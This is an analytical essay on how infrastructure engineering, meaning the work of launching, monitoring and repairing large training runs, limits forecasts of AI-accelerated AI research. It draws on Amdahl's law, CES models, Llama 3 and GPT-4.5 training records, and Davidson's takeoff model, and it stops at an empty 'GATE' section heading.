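# Infrastructure engineering as a bottleneck in forecasts of automated AI research

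## What infrastructure engineering is, and how forecasts compute a research speedup

Infrastructure engineering, in an AI laboratory, is the work of building, launching, monitoring and repairing the software and computer clusters used for large training runs. Training turns a program with random settings into a working AI model by running it through an enormous body of examples and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step. The calculation runs on specialised chips. A small test needs a few chips for some hours, while a large run uses thousands for weeks, and any of those chips, or the network between them, can fail during that time.

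Laboratories also use training runs for research. A researcher changes a detail of the method, trains a model with the change, and checks whether it does better. AI systems now help with this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes leading companies that use their newest models for research before releasing them to the public.

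Several groups have tried to forecast how much AI will speed up AI research. The speedup is how many times faster software progress in AI (better algorithms and training methods, as opposed to more chips) goes with AI help than without it. A speedup of 10 would fit ten years of such progress into one, leaving people that much less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond. Most of the forecasts start from AI that writes code as well as good engineers do. Few include a separate quantity for infrastructure engineering, so it is hard to tell from their results what would happen if people still had to do that work.

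### One idea, from a small test to a large run

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI and sorted their day-to-day work into steps. One example of such work is reducing the compute used by attention, the part of a language model that relates each word in a text to the others.

The research scientist picks the idea, which requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. Six of the eight interviewees stressed how important this choice is, though it takes few hours. A research engineer, often the same person, then writes the code and tries it on a small model. One interviewee had spent at least a month on variants of attention like this one. Another estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging.

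If the small test looks good, the laboratory will want to know whether the gain survives at scale, where the model no longer fits on one chip. The infrastructure engineering for that larger test includes dividing the calculation among many chips, securing a share of the cluster, writing the scripts that submit and watch the job, and tracking down faults in the network or the hardware. One of Owen's interviewees spent part of his working time filling in a big spreadsheet of planned runs and their timetable. Another said that if a model failed to load from a saved copy, he would run it on a single machine, confirm that it trained properly, then add machines and complications one at a time until the fault came back.

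Infrastructure engineering also includes keeping the large run going by reading logs, spotting failing machines, fixing errors and restarting. When the run ends, the researcher uses the result to decide whether the new attention mechanism did better, then starts again with the next idea.

| Step | Who does it | Infrastructure engineering? | Ease of automation (Epoch AI interviews, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
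| Choosing the idea | Research scientist | No | Harder; unclear for detailed planning |
| Coding and debugging a small version | Research engineer | No | Easier |
| Making it run across many chips | Research engineer or infrastructure team | Yes | Unclear |
| Keeping the run alive | Research engineer or infrastructure team | Yes | Easier, though it may need high reliability |
| Reading the result | Research scientist | No | Harder |

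The ratings in the last column are eight people's impressions from before today's coding agents, so they deserve little weight as predictions. The reasons behind them hold up better. Owen found that training data for AI systems lacks many of the details of organising a large run. One interviewee said that much of his work was dealing with problems in large clusters, which nobody writes up in a research paper. Interviewees who run small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task, while those who worked directly on large ones described a significant challenge. A forecaster who mostly asks people who run small experiments how AI research works will therefore hear very little about infrastructure.

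Experts disagree about how long infrastructure engineering will need people. Toner and colleagues describe one possible future in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still operate the data centres, which slows progress. Later in the same report, they rank research tasks by roughly how difficult they are for AI, and put managing compute clusters in the easiest group, with coding and debugging. The two accounts are compatible if the first refers to physical work in data centres and the second to managing clusters through software. Definitions of automation can also be unclear about which infrastructure work they include. For instance, the milestone in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an automated coder, meaning "full automation of coding", and whether that includes fixing a faulty cluster depends on what counts as coding.

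AI can shorten a large experiment by speeding up the steps around the computing. Suppose the new attention mechanism takes 10 days to code and test at small scale, 5 days to get running across the cluster, 20 days of computing, 3 days of stoppages and 2 days to analyse, for a total of 40 days. If AI makes the coding, testing and analysis instantaneous, 28 days remain. If AI also does the infrastructure work instantly and prevents every stoppage, 20 days remain, and only faster chips or a smaller run can shorten those.

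### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind that timetable is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, a fraction s of it cannot go faster, and the rest goes k times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If s is 0.1 and AI does the other nine tenths of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. If AI does that part a hundred times faster, the speedup is 9.2. However large k becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/s, which here is 10. In the invented timetable, 28 of the 40 days go to work that AI can't speed up if it only codes and analyses, so s is 0.7 and the speedup can't exceed about 1.4.

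The s in this formula is a share of elapsed time, which is easy to confuse with a share of working hours. The two can differ greatly, because an engineer may spend a few hours on a fault that holds up a cluster for days, or look after a three-week run while doing other work.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that assumption. Toner and colleagues contrast the Amdahl picture with one in which the accelerating research soon automates whatever was holding it back, so s shrinks. If s falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100, and the forecast then depends on how many months the fall takes. In another of their pictures, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and s never reaches zero.

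The same algebra appears in economics. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a training method with two necessary processes, where total compute is the sum of what each process uses and AI improves only one of them. If both use the same amount of compute at the start and AI cuts one's use by a factor of a hundred, overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.98. Further improvements to that process add almost nothing. They call the result a growth spurt, which stalls until AI starts to improve the other process.

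### Labour, compute and how far one replaces the other

Amdahl's law leaves no room for substitution, and laboratories do substitute. With fewer chips to hand, researchers can think harder about which runs deserve them. Most forecasts therefore use a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies it to AI research like this:

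Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour (human and AI together), and α is the weight between compute and labour, which Forethought sets at 0.5. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can substitute for the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead.

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), and every doubling of labour multiplies progress by 1.4 when α is 0.5. At ρ = −2 labour and compute are strong complements. With the same α and the same chips, ten times the labour gives 1.4 times the progress, and so does a million times the labour. At minus infinity, known as the Leontief case, output equals the scarcer input, so extra labour on the same chips adds nothing. For any ρ below zero, adding labour alone cannot raise progress above a ceiling of α^(1/ρ)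 times today's pace. With α at 0.5, Forethought gives ceilings of 2 for ρ = −1 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. The other entries below follow from the formula, with compute fixed and today's pace set at 1.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
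| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −∞ (Leontief) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 are hard to tell apart at ten times the labour but differ threefold at a thousand times. Historical data rarely cover a change in labour that large, so a forecaster who picks ρ is mostly choosing how the model behaves beyond the range of the data.

L does not separate infrastructure engineers from other labour. This would be fine if AI multiplied every kind of labour equally, but here AI multiplies coding and leaves infrastructure to people. Some forecasts handle uneven automation by applying the CES formula a second time, with separate tasks in place of labour and compute. The result then depends mostly on the value of ρ between those tasks. With ρ = 0, enough extra code makes up for any shortage of people to launch the runs, which is absurd if taken literally, because a run that nobody launches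 produces no result. A strongly negative ρ is a more natural choice for coding and infrastructure, even for someone who thinks labour and compute substitute well.

An elasticity, as distinct from an elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which an output changes when one input grows by 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas case above, the elasticity of progress to labour is 0.5 at every scale. With ρ = −1, it starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.001 once labour has grown a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to describe self-improving AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They multiply the elasticities around this loop and add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates with no growth in people or chips. They list several factors that could lower the total, including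 the need for compute to run experiments and, if AI can help with only some parts of research, the need for human labour.

A few forecasters leave labour out of their models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress depends only on the compute for experiments and on how far algorithms have already come, on the grounds that compute may be the main bottleneck. Infrastructure work cannot be a bottleneck in such a model, so automating it cannot speed up progress.

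### The penalty for working in parallel

A hundred engineers do not finish a job a hundred times faster than one would. Growth models represent this with an exponent λ (lambda) below 1, so that L engineers count as L^λ units of research input. If λ is 0.5, a hundred engineers do ten times the work of one. Cunningham and colleagues take this formula from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, and the compute-only forecast just described has the same exponent on compute.

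The exponent combines several causes. Two teams may make the same discovery, and the second discovery adds almost nothing. People need time to coordinate. Some steps also have to wait for others, and this is the cause that slows large runs most. For example, a new run might crash on 20 separate faults before it is stable, with each fault appearing only after the previous one is fixed and the run has gone another six hours. The team would wait five days in total, and adding people could not shorten that unless somebody found a way to expose the faults sooner.

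For such cases an exponent overstates the benefit of adding engineers. The formula has no ceiling, so with λ at 0.5 a ten-thousandfold increase in engineers still makes the job go a hundred times faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to this feature of the standard models. He proposes replacing it with a limit on how much research effort a field can absorb at one time, which rises only as tools for dividing and recombining work improve. He grants that AI workers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start from the same state and share every log, and he expects a large one-time jump in the limit as a result. He says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises after that.

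### Duration, throughput and progress

Discussions of research speed often conflate how long one experiment takes, how many experiments a laboratory completes per month, and how fast its software improves.

Suppose a laboratory's cluster can hold four large runs at a time and each run takes 30 days, so the laboratory completes four a month. With a second cluster of the same size, it would complete eight, but each would still take 30 days. Trammell explains that more compute allows more streams of experiments at once, while shortening each stream takes something like faster chips. Now suppose the first cluster sits idle for a week between runs while engineers prepare the next batch. Throughput falls from 4 to about 3.2 runs a month, though the computing time of each run has not changed. If there are only enough engineers to look after three runs, the fourth slot goes to small tests, even if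 finished code for more large runs is waiting.

Whether that loss matters depends on how much laboratories need large runs. Forethought argues that the real input to progress is the number of experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. Sceptics answer that only runs near the size of the largest models matter, say those that take 1% of a laboratory's compute. Forethought replies that the number of such runs possible worldwide fell over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a fair point against treating large experiments as a hard limit, but it doesn't show how fast progress would have been with more of them.

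Research progress depends on more than experiment throughput. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, breaks a 2,500-fold speedup into four factors: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, eliminating the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per run. The first two increase progress at the same throughput, and the last two increase throughput. In this breakdown, infrastructure engineers would contribute mainly by preventing wasted runs, which is worth at most a factor of 2.

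Experiment length matters when one experiment has to wait for the result of another. If each large run takes 30 days and builds on the one before, a line of research gets about twelve runs a year, whatever the throughput. Neither the CES function nor the exponent λ includes experiment length, so a forecaster can use both to calculate a tenfold speedup even if every large run takes as long as it does today.

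## Where the time goes in a large training run

In 2024 Meta published an unusually detailed record of what interrupted the training of Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. The run used about 16,000 GPUs, the chips on which laboratories do most of their training. Each GPU calculates its part, exchanges results with the others and waits for the slowest before continuing, so a single failed GPU can stop the whole job. The job regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume from the latest one after a crash.

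### Interruptions during the run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU faults were the largest group, accounting for 58.7% of the unexpected stops by Meta's percentages and 64% by the counts in the same table.

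Despite the interruptions, Meta kept effective training time, the share of elapsed time that the cluster spent on useful training, above 90%. The interruptions therefore took up less than 5.4 of the 54 days, or less than about 17 minutes per stop on average. Engineers had to step in significantly only three times. Ordinary monitoring and restart software handled the other stops, without the AI agents that now help run clusters.

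The count of three interventions understates the labour the run needed, because people first had to write that software. Meta's engineers cut the time the job took to start and to save checkpoints. They used a recorder that logged every exchange between GPUs, and a system that timed out automatically when a broken link left the job hanging. They also built tools to find stragglers, GPUs that work but run slowly, because one straggler can hold back thousands of other GPUs. Much of this work was done before the faults occurred, and effective training time doesn't measure it.

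*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, gives more recent figures from ByteDance. The company's fault-handling system, ByteRobust, reportedly reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones. If each explicit failure had stopped the same run separately, the 3% of lost time would come to about six seconds per stop, far too short to restart a job of that size. Most of the failures must have come in clusters, hit separate jobs or stopped nothing, so the count isn't comparable to Meta's 419. The 97% is more useful, though it is a second-hand report of a company's own measurement.

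Teams with less automation depend more on someone being awake to restart failed jobs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models of up to 40 billion parameters on a brand-new cluster, where someone had to submit a new job by hand after every error. It adds that a standard feature of the queueing software can automate much of this. If a job fails at midnight once a week and nobody resubmits it until eight in the morning, the cluster loses 8 of the week's 168 hours, nearly 5%, waiting for a task that takes a minute.

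*LLM360 K2* (2025) gives a similar account of training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. Hardware failed almost every week, and the team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use. When a machine failed, they swapped in a spare and relaunched from the last checkpoint.

Some faults raise no alarm. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing such problems, describes training that halts because one exchange between GPUs gets stuck. The GPUs can then sit idle until somebody notices and restarts the job, so a few minutes of an engineer's attention can save days of cluster time.

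Runs before Llama 3 lost far more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites a run that took about 57 days instead of about 25 and attributes the 56% of wasted time to failures. It also cites Meta's logs for OPT, an earlier model, which record over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. Llama 3 stopped roughly three times as often as OPT on 16 times as many GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a similar ratio between two Meta figures, a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The hardware differed, so these comparisons can't show how failures grow with scale, but they suggest that better engineering can keep the losses small even as failures become more frequent.

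Judging by Llama 3 and ByteRobust, a well-run laboratory loses between 3% and 10% of a large run's elapsed time to interruptions. Eliminating that loss would have shortened Llama 3's 54 days of training by less than six days.

Effective training time, however, counts an hour as useful whether the chips are working fast or slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system trained on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% of the chips' theoretical peak, so nearly half of their arithmetic capacity went unused even while the run was going. No real system reaches 100%, but poor tuning can waste much more time than crashes do. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the clearest example.

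### The preparation and repair of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, calling it "our largest and best model for chat yet" (*Introducing GPT-4.5*, 2025). Later that year it published a conversation about the training run with three of the people who built the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pre-training; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, a researcher. Two sets of notes record much of what they said. *GPT 4.5* is a page of transcribed quotations with an engineer's comments. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-made summary that garbles at least one speaker's name, so its quotations may not be exact.

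According to Deciphr, the project began about two years before the conversation, when the team knew that a large new cluster was coming. Work started about a year before the training run. The machine-learning and systems teams designed the model and the infrastructure together, starting six to nine months before launch. Meanwhile, the company did several very large trial runs to remove risks and checked whether each planned improvement still helped as the models grew.

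That year combined infrastructure preparation with research and trial runs, which needed computing time of their own. The trial runs were also large-scale experiments that somebody had to launch and look after. Some of the infrastructure work was new, and a smaller project would have avoided it. No single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several clusters at once, and Tootoonchian said that the software used for GPT-4 could not have done this unchanged.

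The run started with known problems. According to Deciphr, failure rates were high at first, as usual with a new generation of hardware, and later fell considerably. The run was also slow. Tootoonchian recalled that as the team fixed things during the run, the estimated time to completion on its status tracker fell from about two years to "something tangible". He did not give the final figure. If, hypothetically, the estimate fell from 24 months to six, the repairs were equivalent to having four times as many chips, whereas eliminating every interruption in the Llama 3 run would have been equivalent to having at most 11% more.

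One fault, for example, crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to dismiss easily. The team voted on several suspected causes, and the real one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function, in a rarely used part of PyTorch, the popular software library that the training code ran on. Once an engineer found it, a one-line fix also cleared up several other faults that had looked unrelated.

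An AI system that is good at debugging might well have found that line sooner, since the whole search took place in code and logs. This gives some support to the view that the systems that automate coding will also automate infrastructure engineering. However, evidence about a fault that appears once in a thousand steps of a giant run accumulates slowly, even for a very capable investigator.

Tootoonchian also said that the existing system was "at the edge of what we could keep up with", and that the next tenfold increase in scale would need better fault tolerance so that the burden of keeping the run going would not fall on people. Meta's run, with three interventions in 54 days, seems to have been much easier to maintain, but GPT-4.5 involved more that was new. It used more compute than any earlier OpenAI model, spread across clusters in a way OpenAI's software had not supported before.

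### How many people it takes

Deciphr quotes a speaker saying that GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The notes may have linked this remark to the wrong model, so it is weak evidence for the size of the GPT-4.5 team.

Paino's estimate for repeating an old run is far smaller. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, citing Business Insider, reports that he thought five to ten people could now build GPT-4 again. GPT-4o was a partial test of this, since a much smaller team trained it to about GPT-4's ability using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research. Selsam said this was because knowing that someone else has done something makes it immensely easier to do.

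If these estimates are roughly right, engineers are needed mostly when something is done for the first time, and fewer are needed once the software exists. Most large-scale experiments use a sizeable part of a laboratory's compute without setting a size record, so they can run on a system that already works and should need fewer engineers per chip than GPT-4.5 did. However, the estimate of five to ten people is for the run itself, and probably excludes those who maintain the cluster and shared software it depends on.

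None of these figures separates infrastructure engineers from everyone else. A reliable figure for their share of a laboratory's staff would be useful to forecasters, but it would not give the s in Amdahl's law, which is a share of elapsed time. A contributor list would be an even worse measure of s because it counts names, not hours.

### What researchers expect

Two studies interviewed people who do this work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that the company had enough extra compute to run them. Each researcher chose a real project of at least a month, estimated how much faster it would have gone, and said what would have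 limited the speedup. They then estimated how quickly the company would make three, ten and thirty years' worth of progress.

They estimated an overall speedup of between 2 and 20 times, with a lot of uncertainty, from what amounts to a 900-fold increase in labour. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that tasks were already queueing for compute.

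The researchers expected faster coding to help small experiments more than large ones. Coding accounts for most of the cost of a small experiment, so speeding it up would allow many more of them. Engineers usually fix bugs at small scale before trying a larger run, which leaves less for AI to speed up in the large run. At least one interviewee also thought that large experiments already use their GPUs very efficiently. The interviewees disagreed about whether many small runs could replace a few large ones.

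The GPT-4.5 run is evidence against part of the interviewees' account. After a year of preparation and several large trial runs, OpenAI still launched it with unresolved faults and an estimated finish two years away. Bugs that appear only at scale do take up time, at least in a run larger than any before it. The account may still be right for ordinary large experiments.

Forethought's estimate of 2 to 20 also assumes that the AI copies could do any task a worker does with a computer and an internet connection. That includes nearly all infrastructure engineering except physical work on the machines, and Forethought lists maintaining and expanding physical infrastructure among the things that might not be automated. The estimate is therefore a forecast for a company in which people no longer launch or repair runs, and the speedup would be lower if they did. The sample is only five people, whom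 Forethought found through its own professional contacts and whose views it thinks represent researchers who expect fast progress.

Owen's eight interviews for Epoch AI also covered how soon AI would do the work. Two interviewees thought that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain descriptions. Going by how they spent their time, this could automate at least half of their current work. Two others expected only modest effects, and one interviewee called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between.

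Owen also asked what tests would show that AI could do this work. He showed the interviewees a proposed debugging test involving an error in CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's GPUs. Six of the eight thought that AI able to solve similar problems would speed up research significantly. Nobody proposed a concrete test for organising distributed training, which involves getting one calculation to run across many machines, though two stressed its importance. Tests like these would have given forecasters a fair measure of AI's progress in debugging but almost no information about its progress in infrastructure.

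### A 100-day cycle

Published runs don't supply a complete timetable from idea to result, so the following numbers are invented. A laboratory runs one large experiment in a cycle of 100 days:

- 40 days of infrastructure preparation, such as adapting the code to the cluster and testing it on more and more machines
- 20 days of other preparation, such as design and coding
- 30 days of computing
- 5 days of repair while the run is stopped
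- 5 days of analysis

People do the work in 70 of the 100 days, and 45 of those days are infrastructure engineering.

If AI makes all the human work except infrastructure ten times faster, preparation takes 40 + 2 days, computing still takes 30, repair still takes 5 and analysis takes half a day. The total is 77.5 days, a speedup of 1.3. If AI also does the infrastructure work ten times faster, the cycle takes 4 + 2 + 30 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 37 days, a speedup of 2.7. With unlimited labour of every kind, only the computing is left, and the speedup is 3.3. If people still do the infrastructure work, further progress in coding could not raise the speedup above 100/75, or about 1.3.

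These results assume that the laboratory does one thing at a time, which no large laboratory does. Engineers can prepare the next run while the current one computes. If one team works this way, a result arrives every 70 days, because each run needs 70 days of human work, and the cluster is free for other jobs half of the time. With two such teams, the laboratory has a new run ready every 35 days, which is exactly how long the cluster needs for a run and its repairs.

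| Days between results (speedup) | One step at a time | One team, overlapping runs | Two teams, overlapping runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| All but infrastructure 10× faster | 77.5 (1.3×) | 47.5 (1.5×) | 35 (1.0×) |
| Infrastructure 10× faster too | 37 (2.7×) | 30.5 (2.3×) | 30.5 (1.15×) |
| Unlimited labour | 30 (3.3×) | 30 (2.3×) | 30 (1.17×) |

The last column assumes that jobs are already waiting for compute, which one researcher told Forethought was the case. If a laboratory always has more prepared runs than its cluster can hold, slow preparation does not delay results. Automating the infrastructure work would then produce about 15% more results, all from shorter stoppages, and automating everything else would add none.

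A team that starts preparing its next run before the current one has finished must choose the design without knowing the result. The table does not account for this drawback of overlap. When each run in a line of research depends on the one before, the first column is more accurate, even in a laboratory with plenty of teams.

The five days of repair need different treatment from the 40 days of preparation. While a run is down, its chips produce nothing, so the laboratory in effect loses some of its compute. In the invented cycle, the run computes for 30 days out of 35, an effective training time of 86%, which is lower than Meta's or ByteDance's figure. At 97%, the stoppages would last about one day.

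In the CES formula, this loss reduces K, the compute, rather than L, the labour. A laboratory with an effective training time of 90% gets 90% of the compute it paid for, so eliminating the loss would raise K by 11%. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, that would speed up progress by about 5%. Even if labour were unlimited and only compute limited progress, the increase would be 11%. For the run that took 57 days and should have taken 25, the corresponding increases are 51% and 128%, so a laboratory with poor infrastructure has much more to gain.

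A laboratory limited by compute can become limited by its infrastructure engineers as research speeds up and each experiment needs less computing. In the two-team laboratory, suppose that better algorithms halve the computing in each run and that repair time falls in proportion. The cluster could then take a new run every 17.5 days. If AI has made everything except infrastructure ten times faster, each team still needs 45 days of work per run, so the two teams together deliver a run only every 22.5 days and chips sit idle. If infrastructure were automated as well, a result would arrive every 15.25 days, about 1.5 times as often.

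## Compute-centric economic models: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Whether an infrastructure bottleneck can appear in a forecast depends on how the forecaster divides up the work. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE, two simulations of the whole economy, divide it into many tasks. AI automates more of these tasks as companies train it with more compute. Some of the tasks are part of AI research, so automating them speeds up the automation of the rest.

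Davidson (2023) introduced the Full Takeoff Model, the earlier of the two, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does, and he weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if organisations would profit from the change and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority, and if there were enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people.

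### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson counts computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). His median guess is that experts with the algorithms of 2020 could have trained AI to do every cognitive task with 10^36 FLOP, given two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design the run. The largest training run he knew of had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Better algorithms reduce the physical compute required. The Full Takeoff Model accounts for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling a laboratory's chips.

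He then guesses that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. He admits that the evidence for the size of this gap is thin. Brain sizes and IQ scores suggest that a 100-fold increase would be enough, while language models' progress on different benchmarks suggests a gap of about 100,000-fold. He thinks anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold is plausible.

The time to cross the gap depends on how fast software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending on the largest training run grow. A simple calculation with human investment alone gives eight years. The full simulation, which includes more frictions, gives 12 years without help from AI and five with it.

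| Quantity | Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|
| Training compute for all cognitive tasks | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Training compute for 20% of them | 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Share of tasks at which investors "wake up" and spend much more | 6% |
| Growth in human input to software research after that | about 25% a year |
| Gain in software efficiency per doubling of all research input to date | 1.25 doublings |
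| ρ between tasks | −0.5 |
| Takeoff with these values | about 5 years |

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied parameters. The median takeoff was 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research takeoff is probably longer because AI automates the first 20% of research tasks earlier, before progress has sped up much.

### From automated tasks to software progress

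The fuller version of Davidson's work, his *Takeoff speeds report*, begins with a simplified formula for the yearly input to software research:

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If effective compute grows by about 100% a year, then once f reaches roughly a quarter, AI adds as much to the growth of research input as rising human investment does.

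More research input improves the software, and better software raises effective compute. The next training run can then automate more tasks, and the same chips can run more AI researchers on the tasks already automated. Since each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles software efficiency, fully automated research would keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips, at least until returns fell.

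The simplified formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, but the simulation uses a CES function with ρ = −0.5 between tasks. Abundant AI work on some tasks therefore makes up for scarce human work on others much less in the simulation than in the simplified formula.

The Full Takeoff Model represents experiments as a constant share of software research tasks that only physical compute can perform. It counts only chips, not better algorithms, so it leaves out Forethought's argument that efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments. This choice is cautious, and it suits large-scale experiments better than small ones, since a more efficient algorithm doesn't let a laboratory do more runs that each take a tenth of its cluster. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* says that the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments, which contradicts the main text.

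### Tasks that AI cannot perform

Davidson devotes a chapter to bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't perform and summarizes the argument with an example in which AI automates half of all tasks. The people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, so every remaining task gets twice as many workers and total output doubles. AI can then do far more work on its own half than people did. With ρ at −0.5, unlimited AI work on those tasks multiplies output by another four, for a total of eight times the original.

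For any automated share x, the increase lies between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). With his value of ρ, the exponent 1 − 1/ρ is 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

The smallest increase in this table equals the largest speedup that Amdahl's law allows when the rest of the work gets no faster. Davidson's figures are higher because people change jobs and tasks can partly substitute for one another. He calls his evidence for the strength of the bottleneck only weakly relevant.

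Both reasons look doubtful for infrastructure. If AI replaces a laboratory's coders and none of them can look after a large cluster, the increase at 50% automation is between 1× and 4× instead of between 2× and 8×. Davidson lists the assumption that people move to new tasks immediately as a limitation, though he thinks it matters less when AI automates part of a job and the same worker does the rest. This describes a research engineer who stops writing code and spends the day on the cluster. Substitution looks doubtful because writing more code can't replace launching the run that would test it.

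He is stricter about physical equipment, which he assumes no amount of cognitive work can fully replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise the pace of hardware research about 100-fold and world output about sixfold. In software research, the corresponding equipment is the chips used to run experiments.

### Where infrastructure engineering would go

The Full Takeoff Model represents tasks as unnamed points on a scale from 0% to 100%, so a reader who wants to know about infrastructure engineering has to decide where on the scale it belongs.

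Most infrastructure engineering would count as cognitive research tasks, since an engineer can write launch scripts, read logs and trace faults remotely. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats everything that software workers do as cognitive. It has no category for replacing a failed machine by hand, because it assigns every task either to capital or to cognitive work. Cluster stoppages would reduce the physical compute available for experiments, but no task in the model recovers the lost time.

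When AI takes over infrastructure engineering depends on how much training compute the work requires. The same report lists reasons why some tasks require more than others. AI does well on tasks where examples are plentiful, answers are easy to check, or the work requires alertness at all hours. It needs more training for tasks that take a long time or demand very high reliability. Infrastructure engineering includes both kinds of task. Restarting a job that fails at midnight should be automated early. Bringing up a new type of cluster should be automated late, because it takes months, each mistake is expensive, and, as Owen's interviews suggested, training data contains little of the necessary experience.

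Infrastructure engineering's late place in the order of automation matters less if AI masters coding near the end of takeoff. Suppose infrastructure needs ten times as much effective compute as coding. Five years before full automation, the median doubling times in Davidson's simulations are 2.4 years for software efficiency and 2.7 years for computation per dollar. At that pace and with constant spending, a tenfold increase takes about four years. One year before full automation, the doubling times are 0.2 and 0.3 years, and a tenfold increase takes about five months. People would be the only infrastructure engineers for years if AI mastered coding early in takeoff, but for a few months if it did so near the end.

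Those few months do not include the time infrastructure engineers need to prepare the new, larger training runs that improve AI. The simulation calculates the size of the largest run as software efficiency times computation per dollar times spending, with no step for getting the run to work. The definition of the training requirement allows experts two to five years to design the run, but the simulated calendar omits those years. OpenAI took about a year to prepare GPT-4.5, and a laboratory that needs even three months for each new run can't complete several rounds of improvement in five months.

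The omission matters less when the gain comes from better algorithms, because a run with the same number of chips can use infrastructure that already works. Some of the growth near the end of takeoff is of this kind, but the model also has the chip supply growing very fast then, and GPT-4.5 was difficult to train because it used new chips in record numbers.

Davidson acknowledges the problem in general terms. He notes that the simulation omits delays in training and deploying AI, as well as "schlep", the tedious work of developing AI systems, such as gathering data. He therefore expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations. His median for research tasks is five years. The adjustment covers all such frictions together, so it doesn't separate out the extra time due to infrastructure.

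### GATE

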